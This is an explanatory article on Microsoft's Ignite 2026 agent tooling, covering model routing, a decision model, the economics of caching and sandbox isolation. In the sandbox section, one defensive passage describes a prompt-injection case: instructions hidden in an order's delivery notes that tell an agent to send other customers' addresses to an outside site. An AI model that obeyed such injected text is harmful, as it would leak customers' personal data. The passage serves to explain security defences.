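# Microsoft's agent tools at Ignite 2026: model routing, sandboxes, central governance and continuous improvement

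## What Microsoft announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

Microsoft Ignite is the annual conference where Microsoft presents new products to the companies, developers and administrators who use its software. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 November at the Moscone Center in San Francisco, where Microsoft's product teams meet customers and partners (Nopanen, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, 2026). Much of it concerned AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, calling tools until a task is done. Microsoft released several of its own models under the name MAI (Microsoft AI). It also released tools for running agents: a router that picks a model for each request, isolated environments for agents' code, central controls over many agents, and a procedure for improving agents from records of their work.

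According to Microsoft (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella named three aims in the opening keynote: human ambition, customers' ownership of their organisation's intelligence and learning, and trust. The new tools relate most closely to ownership. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) argues that ownership matters commercially because every company can now buy the same frontier models (the most capable ones on sale), so an advantage has to come from combining them with the company's own data and expertise, without depending on a single AI lab. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it offers more than 11,000 models from many developers, and customers who use several of them need somewhere to buy and manage them.

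### One order change, step by step

Suppose an online clothing shop uses an agent to handle order changes. A customer asks to swap a grey jacket for a blue one and have it delivered to the office instead of home.

The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. The model processes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers usually charge by the token. A model call is one request to the model and its answer. A call only produces text, so it can't change anything in the shop's systems by itself. To look up or change the order, the agent needs tools, which are functions that fetch information or perform an action.

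The harness is the software that joins the two. It runs the agent's loop, provides its tools and stores its state. In the first round, the harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness looks it up, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In later rounds, the agent checks whether the grey jacket has shipped, whether the blue one is in stock and whether the price differs, and then updates the order. The loop ends when the model replies to the customer instead of making another tool request.

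A company can write its own harness or rent one. *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* (Hollan, 2026) describes the Microsoft Copilot harness, in which Microsoft runs the loop and the isolated environment, while the customer supplies the knowledge, tools and skills (reusable instructions for a type of task).

A trace is the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results. If the grey jacket arrives at the office anyway, a developer can use the trace to find out whether the model misread the message, the stock tool returned the wrong item or the update failed. Microsoft's *Agent observability in Azure Monitor at Ignite 2026* (2026) lists similar uses, such as finding where an agent spent its time and what caused its costs. It adds that this is harder when a request passes through agents and tools the developer did not build.

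### Why agents changed the economics

A simple chatbot answers a question with one model call. The order-change agent might make twelve, and an agent that repairs software can make dozens. The number of tokens can grow faster than the number of calls, because a harness commonly sends the accumulated record again each time. If the first call contains *s* tokens and each round adds *a* more, then *n* calls send this many input tokens in total:

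*n* × *s* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

If the first call has 2,000 input tokens and each later call has 500 more than the one before, twelve calls use 57,000 input tokens in total, more than 28 times the input of the first call. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which lowers the bill, but the input still grows with each call.

Many of the twelve calls are routine, such as choosing from a few labels to mark the message as an exchange and not a refund. Deciding how the shop's rules apply to a customer who used an expired discount code may take more reasoning. If all twelve calls were the same size and nine could go to a model at a tenth of the price, the task would cost the equivalent of 3.9 frontier calls, a saving of about two-thirds.

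This reasoning underlies much of what Microsoft released. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports the argument that large language models spend time reasoning through classification, prioritisation and checking when a small, narrow "decision model" could choose quickly from a fixed set of answers. The decision model also attaches a confidence score to its answer, so that an application can pass uncertain cases on. But the saving depends on the cheap model being right. If the first call mistakes an exchange for a refund, the remaining eleven may do the wrong work, and correcting it could cost more than the shop saved.

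Giard (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*, noted that many demonstrations at the conference displayed the tokens used and their price, and this openness struck him more than any single product. Microsoft is also trying to make tokens cheaper to produce. Kishan (2026), in *Ignite 2026*, wrote that the company expects its new Maia 300 chip to deliver 40% more tokens per watt than leading systems built on graphics processors. Yeung (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*, describes Microsoft's "Hybrid Intelligence", introduced in October, as a way to run simpler tasks on a worker's own computer and save cloud tokens for harder ones.

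### What Microsoft released

Most of the new models are specialised. MAI-Code-2 is for demanding programming work, and MAI-Code-2-Flash is for everyday coding in high volume. MAI-Image-2.7 generates and edits images, and MAI-Cyber-2-Flash finds and repairs security flaws in code. Microsoft-Decision-1.1, which Microsoft built on Google's Gemma, handles sorting, prioritising and checking. In the clothing shop, a decision model could label the incoming message.

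The model router could send that labelling step to a small model and the discount question to a frontier one. The router existed before Ignite, but Microsoft enlarged its pool to 44 models, turned on automatic selection by default in supported projects, and let companies use it through AI Gateway, a checkpoint for model and tool traffic. In TechTarget's *Microsoft Foundry ties in with Agent 365*, Matthew Flug, an analyst at the research firm IDC, explains the need for such a service by saying there is "no way a developer can keep up with all the models".

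Sandboxes are isolated environments that limit what an agent's code can reach. The shop's agent might write a short program to compare delivery charges, which nobody would review before it ran. Microsoft's *Azure Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore argues that the boundary around such code "must hold on its own". Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, one of the company's sandbox products, are generally available. Microsoft also introduced a manager for AKS, Azure's service for running software across groups of computers, that lets customers run agents on their own machines (*Run models and agents on your own Kubernetes clusters*, 2026).

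A company can watch a single agent directly, but with hundreds it needs to know who owns each one, what it may do and what it costs. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) treats identity, governance and cost controls for agents as a main theme of the event. The new central controls include cost limits and views of all of a company's agents in Foundry, additions to Agent 365, and a standalone version of AI Gateway. Baeke (2026), in *Notes of the week*, describes the gateway as a single governed path to models and tools.

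Microsoft connected two features for improving agents. Insights looks for recurring problems in traces, and Agent Optimizer proposes and tests changes. If the shop's agent keeps asking for an order number that the customer has already given, the optimizer could produce a candidate (a changed version under test) with different instructions. It can also vary the agent's skills or model, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). People decide whether to adopt the candidate. The optimizer never changes an agent in use automatically, according to *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026).

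### Where the tools live

Most of these tools belong to Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud platform for building, running and monitoring AI applications and agents. The shop's developers would work there. GitHub Copilot is Microsoft's product for writing software with AI, and Azure supplies the underlying computing, storage and networks. Agent 365 gives the IT staff, security teams and business managers who administer agents a shared view of them, including agents from other companies.

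Some of these products share infrastructure. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure Container Apps at Ignite'26* (2026) states that the Container Apps infrastructure already runs GitHub Copilot's cloud sandboxes and Foundry's hosted agents, which are agents that run a customer's own code on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft (2026) also reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, though this figure does not show how many of them do regular work.

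### From Ignite 2025 to Ignite 2026

Much of what Microsoft presented in November 2026 had appeared in some form during the previous year.

- November 2025, Ignite 2025: Microsoft made the model router generally available in Foundry. It also introduced Agent 365, as Microsoft (2026) recalls, and ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Foundry overhaul for managing, optimizing AI agents* reported a preview of Foundry Control Plane, a central place to see and control agents.
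- May 2026: Microsoft launched Agent 365.
- June 2026, Build (the company's conference for developers): Container Apps Sandboxes entered preview. Microsoft (2026) expected hosted agents to become generally available by early July and opened a preview of Routines, which run agents on a schedule.
- August 2026: The router reached more regions and its list of models changed, according to The AI Wire's *Microsoft expands Foundry model router to additional regions and refreshes model pool* (2026). The sandboxes were still in preview when Buligini and Kalis (2026) described them in *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes (Preview)*.
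- September 2026: Schuchman (2026), in *Microsoft Foundry expands model choice with voice agents and continuous optimization*, announced a further round of Foundry updates. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Foundry Puts AI Agents on a Schedule and Under Watch*, picked out lower token costs and insights from traces.
- October 2026: InfoQ's *Container Apps Express Reaches GA on a Newly Generally Available Sandbox Layer* (2026) reported the sandboxes' general release. The first Microsoft-Decision model appeared, and the Copilot harness entered public preview, as Brady noted in the October edition of *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (2026).
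- 17–20 November 2026: Ignite 2026.

### What is ready for use

Microsoft releases features in stages. A private preview is open to invited customers, a limited preview to customers Microsoft accepts, and a public preview to anyone. Features may change during preview. Once a feature is generally available (GA), Microsoft supports it for production use. Most entries in the table below follow Brady's list of 24 November 2026, and they are marked only "preview" where the list doesn't specify which kind.

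| Feature | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model router | Picks a model for each request | GA since November 2025 |
| Model router Auto | Automatic model selection | Preview |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | Sorting, prioritising and checking | GA |
| MAI-Code-2-Flash | Everyday coding | GA on GitHub; limited preview in Foundry |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | Generating and editing images | Public preview |
| Microsoft Copilot harness | Runs the agent's loop for the customer | Public preview |
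| Container Apps Sandboxes | Isolate agents' code | GA |
| Hosted-agent egress controls | Limit which outside addresses an agent may contact | GA |
| Foundry on AKS | Runs agents and models on customers' clusters | Limited preview |
| Azure AI Gateway | Applies rules to model and tool traffic | GA |
| Foundry fleet, operations and cost controls | Oversee many agents and their spending | Public preview |
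| Guardrails with custom rules | Apply a company's own safety rules | Private preview |
| Insights | Finds recurring problems in traces | GA |
| Multi-turn evaluation | Tests whole conversations | GA |
| Human annotation | Lets experts rate and comment on traces | Preview |
| New Agent Optimizer features | Propose and test changes to an agent | Preview |
| Programmed Training | Trains models with a customer's own code | Public preview |

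The features for containing and observing agents are mostly further along than those that change how an agent works. Automatic model selection needs particular care because Microsoft has turned it on by default in supported Foundry projects, while Brady lists Model router Auto as a preview. If these are the same feature, as they appear to be, some teams will start with a preview feature they didn't choose.

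### Four kinds of evidence

Microsoft's technical documentation is the best source on what a feature does, which settings it has and what its limits are. It doesn't establish how well the feature performs. For example, a page on the router can describe how it selects a model without showing that it selects well. Microsoft also publishes its own measurements of price and quality. These cover the actual products, but Microsoft, which sells them, chose the tasks and the comparisons.

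Controlled experiments by outside researchers change one thing at a time, so they can show whether routing or automatic revision causes an improvement. However, the researchers often test systems other than Microsoft's, on different tasks. Commentary and reports of use are closer to everyday practice. For example, Microsoft names Nous Research as a company that runs its Hermes Agent in Container Apps Sandboxes. This is evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show whether the isolation would withstand an attack or whether another product would have worked as well.

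## How the model router chooses a model

When the clothing shop's agent sends a model call to the router, the router reads the text, picks a model and forwards the call. The response includes the name of the chosen model, so a trace can show which model handled each step. Microsoft's documentation clearly explains the steps and settings, but only outlines the most important part, which is predicting how well each model will do.

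### Filter, then rank

Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026) divides the choice into two steps. First, the router removes every model that can't serve the request. The call that looks up an order includes tool definitions, so the router removes models that can't use tools. If the customer has attached a photo of the jacket, it also removes models that accept only text. It does the same with models that can't produce the output format the harness needs.

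Developers can make this filter stricter by requiring support for every parameter they set. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, for example, don't support temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. According to Microsoft setup instructions that predate Ignite, the router ignores the developer's temperature setting when it picks one of these models. The call still succeeds, so a developer who set a low temperature for consistent answers might not notice that the router had ignored it.

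Each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *model-router*, lists a window of about a million tokens, but Microsoft warns in its documentation that the smallest window in the pool sets the effective limit, and that a longer call succeeds only if it happens to go to a model with enough room. Microsoft did not name length among the filter checks at Ignite. Teams with very long inputs should therefore restrict the pool to models that can hold them, as Microsoft advises.

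In the second step, the router estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one according to the routing mode. It uses the whole conversation, although Microsoft notes that the latest user message is usually the most informative for routing. Earlier turns can show that a simple message requires a complex task. If a customer writes "yes, go ahead", for example, the agent may have to carry out an exchange with a partial refund and two delivery addresses.

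According to the documentation from before Ignite, the router accepts images but bases its routing decision on the text alone. This is a weakness when a simple question comes with a difficult image. For example, a customer might send a photo of a torn seam and ask "Is this covered?" The filter would remove models that can't process images, but the ranking would not account for how hard the photo may be to judge.

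### What the routing modes do

According to Microsoft, the router's choice depends on which of three modes it is in. In Balanced mode, the default, it picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is close to that of the best model for the prompt, for example within 1% to 2%. Cost mode works the same way with a wider band, for example 5% to 6%. Quality mode picks the model with the highest predicted quality, regardless of price.

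Suppose the shop's agent has to decide whether an expired discount code still applies, and the router makes the following invented predictions:

| Model | Predicted quality (out of 100) | Predicted cost of the call | Mode that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 90 | 4.0 cents | Quality |
| Mid-sized | 89 | 1.5 cents | Balanced |
| Small | 85 | 0.4 cents | Cost |
| Very small | 78 | 0.1 cents | None |

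With a 2% band, a model needs at least 88.2 to qualify, so the router picks the mid-sized model. With a 6% band, the threshold drops to 84.6 and the router picks the small model. For the simpler job of labelling the message as an exchange, all four models might score above 97, and both Balanced and Cost modes would then pick the very small one. Most of the savings should come from calls like this, where the cheap model scores almost as well as the others.

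Researchers who study routing usually write the problem as a single formula. This is the standard formalisation, not one that Microsoft has published for its router. For a request *x*, choose the eligible model *m* that maximises:

*q*(*x*, *m*) − *λ* · *c*(*x*, *m*)

Here *q* is the predicted quality of the model's answer, *c* is the predicted cost, and *λ* (lambda) is how much quality the user would give up to save one unit of money. The mode sets *λ*. With the numbers in the table and cost in cents, the router picks the frontier model at *λ* = 0, as it does in Quality mode. It picks the mid-sized model at *λ* = 1, with a score of 87.5, and the small model at *λ* = 5, with a score of 83.

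The formula and Microsoft's rule can still choose different models. Suppose two models score 90 and 88.5 and cost 1.00 and 0.99 cents. Balanced mode, with its 2% band, would choose the second, losing 1.5 points of quality to save a hundredth of a cent. The formula with *λ* = 1 would choose the first. But the band limits how much predicted quality the router can lose on any one call, while the formula would choose a much worse model if it were cheap enough. Microsoft gives the percentages only as examples, so the actual rule may be more complicated than either version.

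A 2% loss of quality can also matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's task may depend on many calls. Suppose "quality" meant the chance that a call succeeds, and the order change needed all twelve calls to succeed. If each call succeeded 99% of the time, the whole task would succeed about 89% of the time. If each call were 2% less reliable, the whole task would succeed about 70% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the router often finds a cheap model that is just as good and agents can notice and repair some mistakes. But the router scores one call at a time and the shop cares about the finished order, so the shop should test whole tasks before it relies on a mode.

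Microsoft recommends starting in Balanced mode and spending a few weeks watching which models receive the traffic. Teams can then move large background jobs to Cost mode and the most important reasoning tasks to Quality mode. For work that needs the same model every time, Microsoft recommends connecting directly to that model instead of using the router.

### What Microsoft does not disclose

The ranking depends on the estimate of quality. Microsoft describes the estimator as a small, fast machine-learning model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, including question answering, programming, mathematics, summaries and agents' tool calls. It says the estimator is not a large language model ("not an LLM itself"), but its overview page calls the router "a trained language model". Both descriptions can be true if the estimator is a small language model, but they leave its design unclear.

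The documentation doesn't explain how Microsoft scored the answers in the training examples. A score could reflect whether an answer was correct, whether people preferred it or whether another model rated it highly, and these measures can favour different models. For example, a human rater might like a long, friendly reply to the shop's customer even if it gets the refund wrong. Microsoft also gives no error rate for the estimator, so a company using the router can't tell how often a predicted gap of 1% is really 10%.

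Cost is also uncertain, because the router has to choose a model before the length of the answer is known. Customers pay for the extra tokens that reasoning models produce while working through a problem. In one of Microsoft's published sample responses, 128 of the 163 output tokens are reasoning tokens. A model with a low price per token can therefore cost more if it reasons for longer. Microsoft doesn't state whether the router predicts the length of each model's answer or only compares list prices.

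Microsoft says the router adjusts as the pool of models changes, but doesn't say how much testing a new model gets before it joins. Customers can see afterwards which model answered each call, and they can compare the router with a fixed model on their own prompts, but they can't inspect the predictions behind the router's choices.

### The pool and its limits

The number of models the router can choose from has grown quickly. Microsoft's documentation lists four models for the May 2025 version and eight for the August 2025 version, all from OpenAI. It lists 28 for the November 2025 version, which is still current. Shortly before Ignite, the catalogue entry for that version listed 43: 24 from OpenAI, ten from Anthropic, three from Elon Musk's xAI, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one from Meta, and three GLM and Kimi models. None was Microsoft's own, but at Ignite the total reached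 44 and Microsoft included its Microsoft AI division among the providers.

The router can choose Anthropic's Claude models only if the customer has first deployed them, that is, set up access to them in its own Foundry account. Otherwise, it can choose from only 33 of the 43 models in the catalogue. According to setup instructions from before Ignite, the router chooses only among OpenAI models when an agent uses the tools built into Foundry Agent Service. If that restriction still applies, these agents can use models of different sizes and prices, but only from one developer.

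The pool also changes without a new version number. Microsoft added 21 models and removed six between the list of 28 and the list of 43, all under the version name 2025-11-18. A shop that deployed the router with default settings would have received these changes automatically. InfoQ (2026) examined one such refresh in August, in which Microsoft added two models and removed four, and agreed with a critic named Jagtap that the format of the answers can stay the same while "the application's business outcome changes". For example, the shop's agent might begin to interpret the returns policy more strictly even though nobody at the shop had changed anything.

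Customers can prevent this by choosing a subset, a list of models the router may use. New models then stay out until the customer adds them. A subset can also enforce company policy, for instance by allowing only models that the security team has approved. When a model is unavailable, the router normally sends the request to the next most suitable model, but with a subset it chooses only from the list. Microsoft therefore advises customers to include at least two models, since a router with one model has no fallback and becomes "an expensive passthrough".

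Using the router adds a markup on input tokens to the normal price of whichever model answers (Microsoft, 2026). The markup matters most to customers who send only hard requests. If the router sent all of those requests to the frontier model they already used, they would pay more than before and gain only the fallback. Microsoft expects the greatest benefit for workloads that mix easy and hard requests, and it reports savings on benchmarks both like and unlike the training data.

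### Auto and a deployed router

Developers can use the router in two ways. With Auto, which is in preview, a developer writes "auto" in place of a model's name and sends the request to the company's Foundry address, without setting anything up first. Auto works in all 32 cloud regions where Microsoft offers the router.

The other way is to deploy a router, which is generally available. The developer names the router and can give it a routing mode, a subset of models and its own rate limit (the number of requests or tokens it may process per minute). A deployed router can also use Data Zone Standard, an option that keeps processing within a geographic zone such as the European Union. The shop might try Auto first, then deploy a router before customers use the agent, changing only the model name in its code.

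Each deployment has one routing mode, which can be too coarse for an agent whose calls vary so much. At Ignite, Microsoft introduced a preview of per-request controls, which let developers steer individual calls. The shop could keep Balanced mode for most of an order change and request more careful treatment of the discount question. The shop's code then has to make some of the routing decisions, but the shop knows things the router can't infer from the text, such as how much a wrong refund would cost.

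Another preview feature, "your deployments first", favors models the customer has already deployed. If a company has paid in advance for reserved capacity on a model, another call to that model adds almost no cost, even if its list price is higher than a rival's. In the formula above, *c* should therefore be the added cost of the call, which can differ from the list price.

The router works with many tools for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the software development kits of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It accepts requests in the widely used Chat Completions format. Support for the newer Responses format and Anthropic's Messages format is in preview, as is automatic model selection in AI Gateway.

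### Why changing models can cost more than it saves

An agent sends its growing record again with every call, and prompt caching reduces the cost of doing so. After a model processes the start of a request, the provider stores the result for a while. If the next request to the same model begins with the same text, the provider reuses the stored result and charges less for that part. In Microsoft's sample response, 3,200 of 3,254 input tokens came from the cache.

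Other models can't use the stored result, so when the router switches models mid-conversation, the new model has to process the entire conversation at full price. As an example with invented prices, suppose a conversation has grown to 50,000 tokens. The current model charges $0.30 per million cached tokens, so sending the conversation again costs $0.015. A cheaper model charges $1 per million uncached tokens, so the first call to it costs $0.05. After that, it charges $0.10 per million cached tokens, or $0.005 per call.

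Changing models costs an extra $0.035 on the first call and saves $0.01 on each later one. The total costs, including the first call, compare as follows:

| Further calls after the first | Stay with the current model | Change to the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.015 | $0.050 |
| 2 | $0.045 | $0.060 |
| 3 | $0.060 | $0.065 |
| 4 | $0.075 | $0.070 |
| 8 | $0.135 | $0.090 |

The switch saves money overall only if the shop makes at least four more calls after the first. The number of further calls must exceed the extra cost of the first call divided by the saving on each later one, here $0.035 ÷ $0.01 = 3.5. The example leaves out the new text in each round and the price of the answers. If the cheaper model also saved $0.004 per call on output, three further calls would be enough. But if the router soon needed the stronger model again, the provider might have deleted that model's cache,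 and the shop would have to pay the full price again.

Caching therefore weakens the simple case for routing. Sending nine of the shop's twelve calls to a model at a tenth of the price would save about two-thirds if the cost of each call didn't depend on which model handled the earlier ones. When easy and hard steps alternate, a router that considers only the next step may keep discarding caches that would have saved more than the cheaper model does.

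Session affinity, also in preview, addresses this problem. At each step of a long task, the router may stay with the current model if that model's cache is probably still available and its estimated quality is comparable to that of the other eligible models. The quality condition lets the router leave a small model when the conversation becomes difficult, which is why Microsoft calls the feature adaptive. NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing* describes a simpler scheme, in which the router recognises a conversation by its opening text and normally keeps it on the model it first settled on.

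Even an adaptive router can only estimate how long a conversation will last. In the example, changing models is worthwhile if eight more calls follow, but not if the customer is satisfied after two. Microsoft hasn't explained whether or how the router estimates this. A smaller subset of models should help, because consecutive calls are more likely to go to the same one.

### A model that only makes decisions

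The router chooses which model will answer, while Microsoft-Decision-1.1 chooses an answer from a list that the developer has written. The shop could give it the customer's message and ask whether this is an exchange, a refund, a delivery question or a complaint. *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry* (Nopanen, 2026) compares using a general-purpose model for such work to "hiring a novelist to sort your mail".

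Nopanen sorted the questions that the first version could answer into three types: yes or no, which one, and how much. In the shop, the agent could ask whether it has enough information to change the order, which tool to use next, and how urgent a complaint is. The new version can also mark every option that applies, which suits a message with both a complaint and a refund request. It accepts images, so the shop could use it to sort photos of damaged clothes. *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists assessing other models' responses as another use.

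Kim and Qardahji write in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* that the first version of the model returns a probability for every possible answer. It doesn't write an explanation. For the grey jacket, the probabilities might be 93% exchange, 5% refund and 2% delivery question.

Passing uncertain cases on works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a 90% probability, about 90% of them are correct. An overconfident model might be right only 70% of the time when it reports 90%, so the shop would let through far more mistakes than it expected. Microsoft reports that the new version is better calibrated than the first and suggests that developers use its confidence to decide when to ask for review.

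The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs *L*, a review costs *R* and the reviewer is always right, the application should act alone when the model's confidence is above 1 − *R*/*L*. This rule comes from standard decision theory, not from Microsoft. If a wrongly processed refund costs the shop $10 and having a person check a refund costs 50 cents, the threshold is 95%, so the 93% result for the grey jacket would go to a person. If the mistake cost only $2, the threshold would fall to 75% and the agent could continue without a review. The shop would still have to check the model's calibration on its own messages, because a model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident about clothing returns.

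Microsoft built the model on Google's Gemma 4 26B A4, whose name indicates 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with about 4 billion active at a time. The company then trained the model further on making decisions and wrote its own software to run it. Microsoft reports an average accuracy of 78.8% on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions kept out of the training data. In its comparison, the model led in seven of nine ability categories. It was also more than twice as fast as its predecessor, released a month earlier.

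An average of 78.8% means the model got roughly one answer in five wrong. The benchmarks vary in difficulty, so the figure doesn't predict how often the model would misread a request to exchange a jacket. The option to defer matters because an agent that made twelve decisions at that accuracy without asking for help would very likely get at least one wrong.

The low price is the strongest argument for trying it. Microsoft charges $0.042 per million input tokens for its standard global service and between $0.046 and $0.050 for processing within a particular region. Output is free. If a customer's message and the list of options came to 500 tokens, a million decisions would cost $21. Even the 50-cent review in the example would cost more than 20,000 of these decisions combined, so the shop's spending would depend almost entirely on how many cases the model passed along.

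Microsoft-Decision-1.1 is generally available in Foundry and through the model marketplaces OpenRouter and Vercel. Microsoft doesn't describe it as part of the model router, but a developer could build a simple router with it by asking it whether a message needs a frontier model and sending the uncertain cases to one. The developer would have to maintain this router, but would know the question, the options and the threshold behind every choice.

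### Automatic selection in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot also has an "Auto" setting, which is easy to confuse with Auto in Foundry. GitHub introduced it as a preview in September 2025 for Copilot users in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. When a programmer picks "Auto" from the model menu, GitHub chooses one of the models that the programmer's subscription and employer allow.

At launch, GitHub's model selection depended largely on which models had spare capacity, so that programmers would wait less and hit fewer usage limits. GitHub gave paying subscribers a discount for using it and described selection by task difficulty as a later goal. The Foundry router, by contrast, has estimated each model's quality for each prompt from the start. It also offers settings that Copilot's model menu lacks, such as the three routing modes and the option to choose a subset of models.

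The shop's developers might use Copilot's model selection while they write the agent, and the Foundry router for the agent's calls once customers are using it. They could also connect GitHub Copilot to a router they have deployed in Foundry. The shop's own routing mode and list of models would then apply to its developers' coding requests as well as to the agent's calls. Microsoft supports the same arrangement for competing coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

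## How the sandboxes isolate an agent's work

Even if the router picks an excellent model, it may write a program that does damage. For example, the clothing shop's script for comparing delivery charges would run before anyone had read it, and a mistake could delete the wrong folder or use up the computer's memory.

The agent can also go wrong because of something it reads. Instructions and data both reach the model as text, so it can mistake data for an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an attacker could use an order's delivery notes to tell the agent to look up other customers' addresses and send them to an outside website. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the training doesn't always work. A sandbox can limit the damage even when the model obeys the attacker and nobody notices.

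### What an agent's code shares with its neighbours

How well a sandbox contains code depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs normally have to go through the kernel to read a disk or use the network, and the kernel checks their permissions first.

A process is a running program. The kernel gives each process its own memory, but processes under the same user account can usually open the same files. If the shop ran the delivery script as an ordinary process beside its website, the script might be able to read the website's passwords.

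A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files and the network, so the script would see only what the shop had put in its container. But ordinary containers on the same machine share one kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could expose every container.

A virtual machine (VM) behaves like a separate computer and has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the physical machine among the VMs and keeps them apart. A micro-VM is a stripped-down VM that starts quickly. If a script gained control of its micro-VM's kernel, the hypervisor would still separate it from the other VMs. Hypervisors can have flaws too, but untrusted code usually has fewer ways to interact with a hypervisor than with a full kernel.

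| | Process | Container | Micro-VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Own | Own | Own |
| Files | Usually shared | Own view | Own disk |
| Kernel | Shared | Shared | Own |
| Physical machine | Shared | Shared | Shared |

The separation also protects the shop's customers from each other. Microsoft (2026) argued in April that agents, unlike web applications, can't safely serve many users from one container, because they write files, run code and use credentials. One customer's session could expose another's data. Neowin's *Microsoft launches hosted agents in Foundry with secure sandboxes* reports that Microsoft therefore gives every hosted-agent session its own VM-isolated sandbox, with files that persist between uses.

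### Where a customer can get a sandbox

At Ignite, Microsoft named Azure Container Instances (ACI) as the base for running agents on Azure. ACI starts containers on request, so customers don't have to manage virtual machines themselves. Despite the name, its sandboxes don't share a kernel. The customer packages software as a container, and ACI runs it in a micro-VM. Microsoft offers three ways to use this base:

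- In Foundry, Microsoft manages the sandbox, both for the Copilot harness (in public preview) and for hosted agents.
- AKS Sandboxes are for organisations that already use Kubernetes, the system for running containers across many machines on which AKS is built.
- Azure's native interfaces let a developer's own program request a sandbox, send it work and collect the results. The shop would keep its own harness and choice of models.

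AKS already had a feature called Pod Sandboxing. It gives each pod (a small group of containers that run together) its own lightweight VM and kernel, according to *Enabling Kata Containers on AKS*, a guide from the open-source Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox. Pod Sandboxing serves the same purpose as the new AKS Sandboxes, though the two may not be the same product.

A hosted agent runs entirely inside its sandbox, so any credentials it holds are there too. With the native interfaces, the shop could keep the harness outside the sandbox and run only the delivery script inside it. This takes more work, but a faulty script could then access fewer secrets.

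Another option is Azure Container Apps Sandboxes, which are generally available and which Microsoft documents in the most detail. In September, Hulme (2026) promoted them in *Designing agent-first platforms with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* as a basis for companies' own agent platforms.

Microsoft says Foundry's hosted agents run on both ACI and the Container Apps infrastructure. This would make sense if Container Apps Sandboxes run on ACI's micro-VMs, but that is an inference. For customers, the main attraction of Container Apps Sandboxes is their ready-made controls for pausing, copying and restricting each sandbox.

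Container Apps also has an older feature, Dynamic Sessions, which provides an isolated environment from a pool and discards it after use. It would suit the delivery script, which runs once and doesn't need to save anything. Microsoft's *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes* recommends sandboxes for work that has to keep its files or resume after a pause.

### The life of one sandbox

Suppose a hotel tells the shop that its order of 400 staff uniforms arrived incomplete. The agent has to compare the hotel's spreadsheet with the shop's delivery records, and it may need to ask the hotel a question partway through.

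The shop's developers set up a sandbox group, which belongs to one cloud region and can hold thousands of sandboxes. The harness then creates a sandbox from a disk image, a stored copy of an operating system and programs such as Python. During the preview, Microsoft offered four sizes, from a quarter of a processor core with 0.5 GB of memory to two cores with 4 GB. The default was one core with 2 GB. Microsoft says a sandbox starts in under a second because it keeps images cached and machines warm.

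The harness uploads the spreadsheet and the delivery records to the sandbox, runs the agent's script there and reads the output. It can also attach a volume, which is storage that exists separately from the sandbox. One type of volume can serve several sandboxes at once, and a faster type can serve only one.

The agent finds that 30 uniforms went to a second address and asks the hotel whether it has a branch there. The sandbox can stop automatically while the agent waits. In the example in Microsoft's *Sandbox lifecycle*, the sandbox stops after 60 idle seconds, and Azure deletes it after ten minutes. The shop would need a much longer deletion time because the hotel might not reply until the next day.

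The shop can choose what Azure saves during the pause. In memory mode, Azure saves both memory and disk, so the script can continue from the middle of a calculation. In disk mode, it saves only the files, and the script has to start again. When the hotel replies, the harness resumes the sandbox, which Microsoft says also takes under a second.

A **snapshot** is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory and disk at one moment, from which the harness can create new sandboxes. The shop could install its spreadsheet tools once, take a snapshot and start every later job from it. It could also start ten sandboxes from the same snapshot and have each check 40 uniforms. Developers should take the snapshot before they load any customer's data, because every sandbox created from it would otherwise receive a copy of that data.

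With ACI, an application can restore a snapshot on a different physical machine, so Azure doesn't have to keep the original machine free while the hotel looks for the missing uniforms. But restoring may take longer than the advertised one second. Microsoft's *Capture and restore snapshots* mentions a short warm-up, and its sample program waits 15 seconds before it reads a file from the new sandbox. The guide dates from the preview and the wait may be longer than necessary, so a company that needs quick replies should time its own jobs.

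Deleting a snapshot doesn't delete the sandboxes the shop has already created from it. If the hotel asks the shop to erase its data, the developers should check the sandboxes, snapshots and volumes separately.

Programs can perform all these steps through Microsoft's interfaces. Developers can also manage sandboxes by hand in a web portal or Visual Studio Code, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Azure Container Apps Sandboxes in Visual Studio Code* (2026).

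### Why pausing saves money

An agent may work for three minutes and then wait six hours for an answer. Azure charges for processor time and memory by the second, and only while a sandbox is running. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps pricing*, sandboxes are billed at the rates of the Consumption plan, the pay-as-you-go option for Container Apps.

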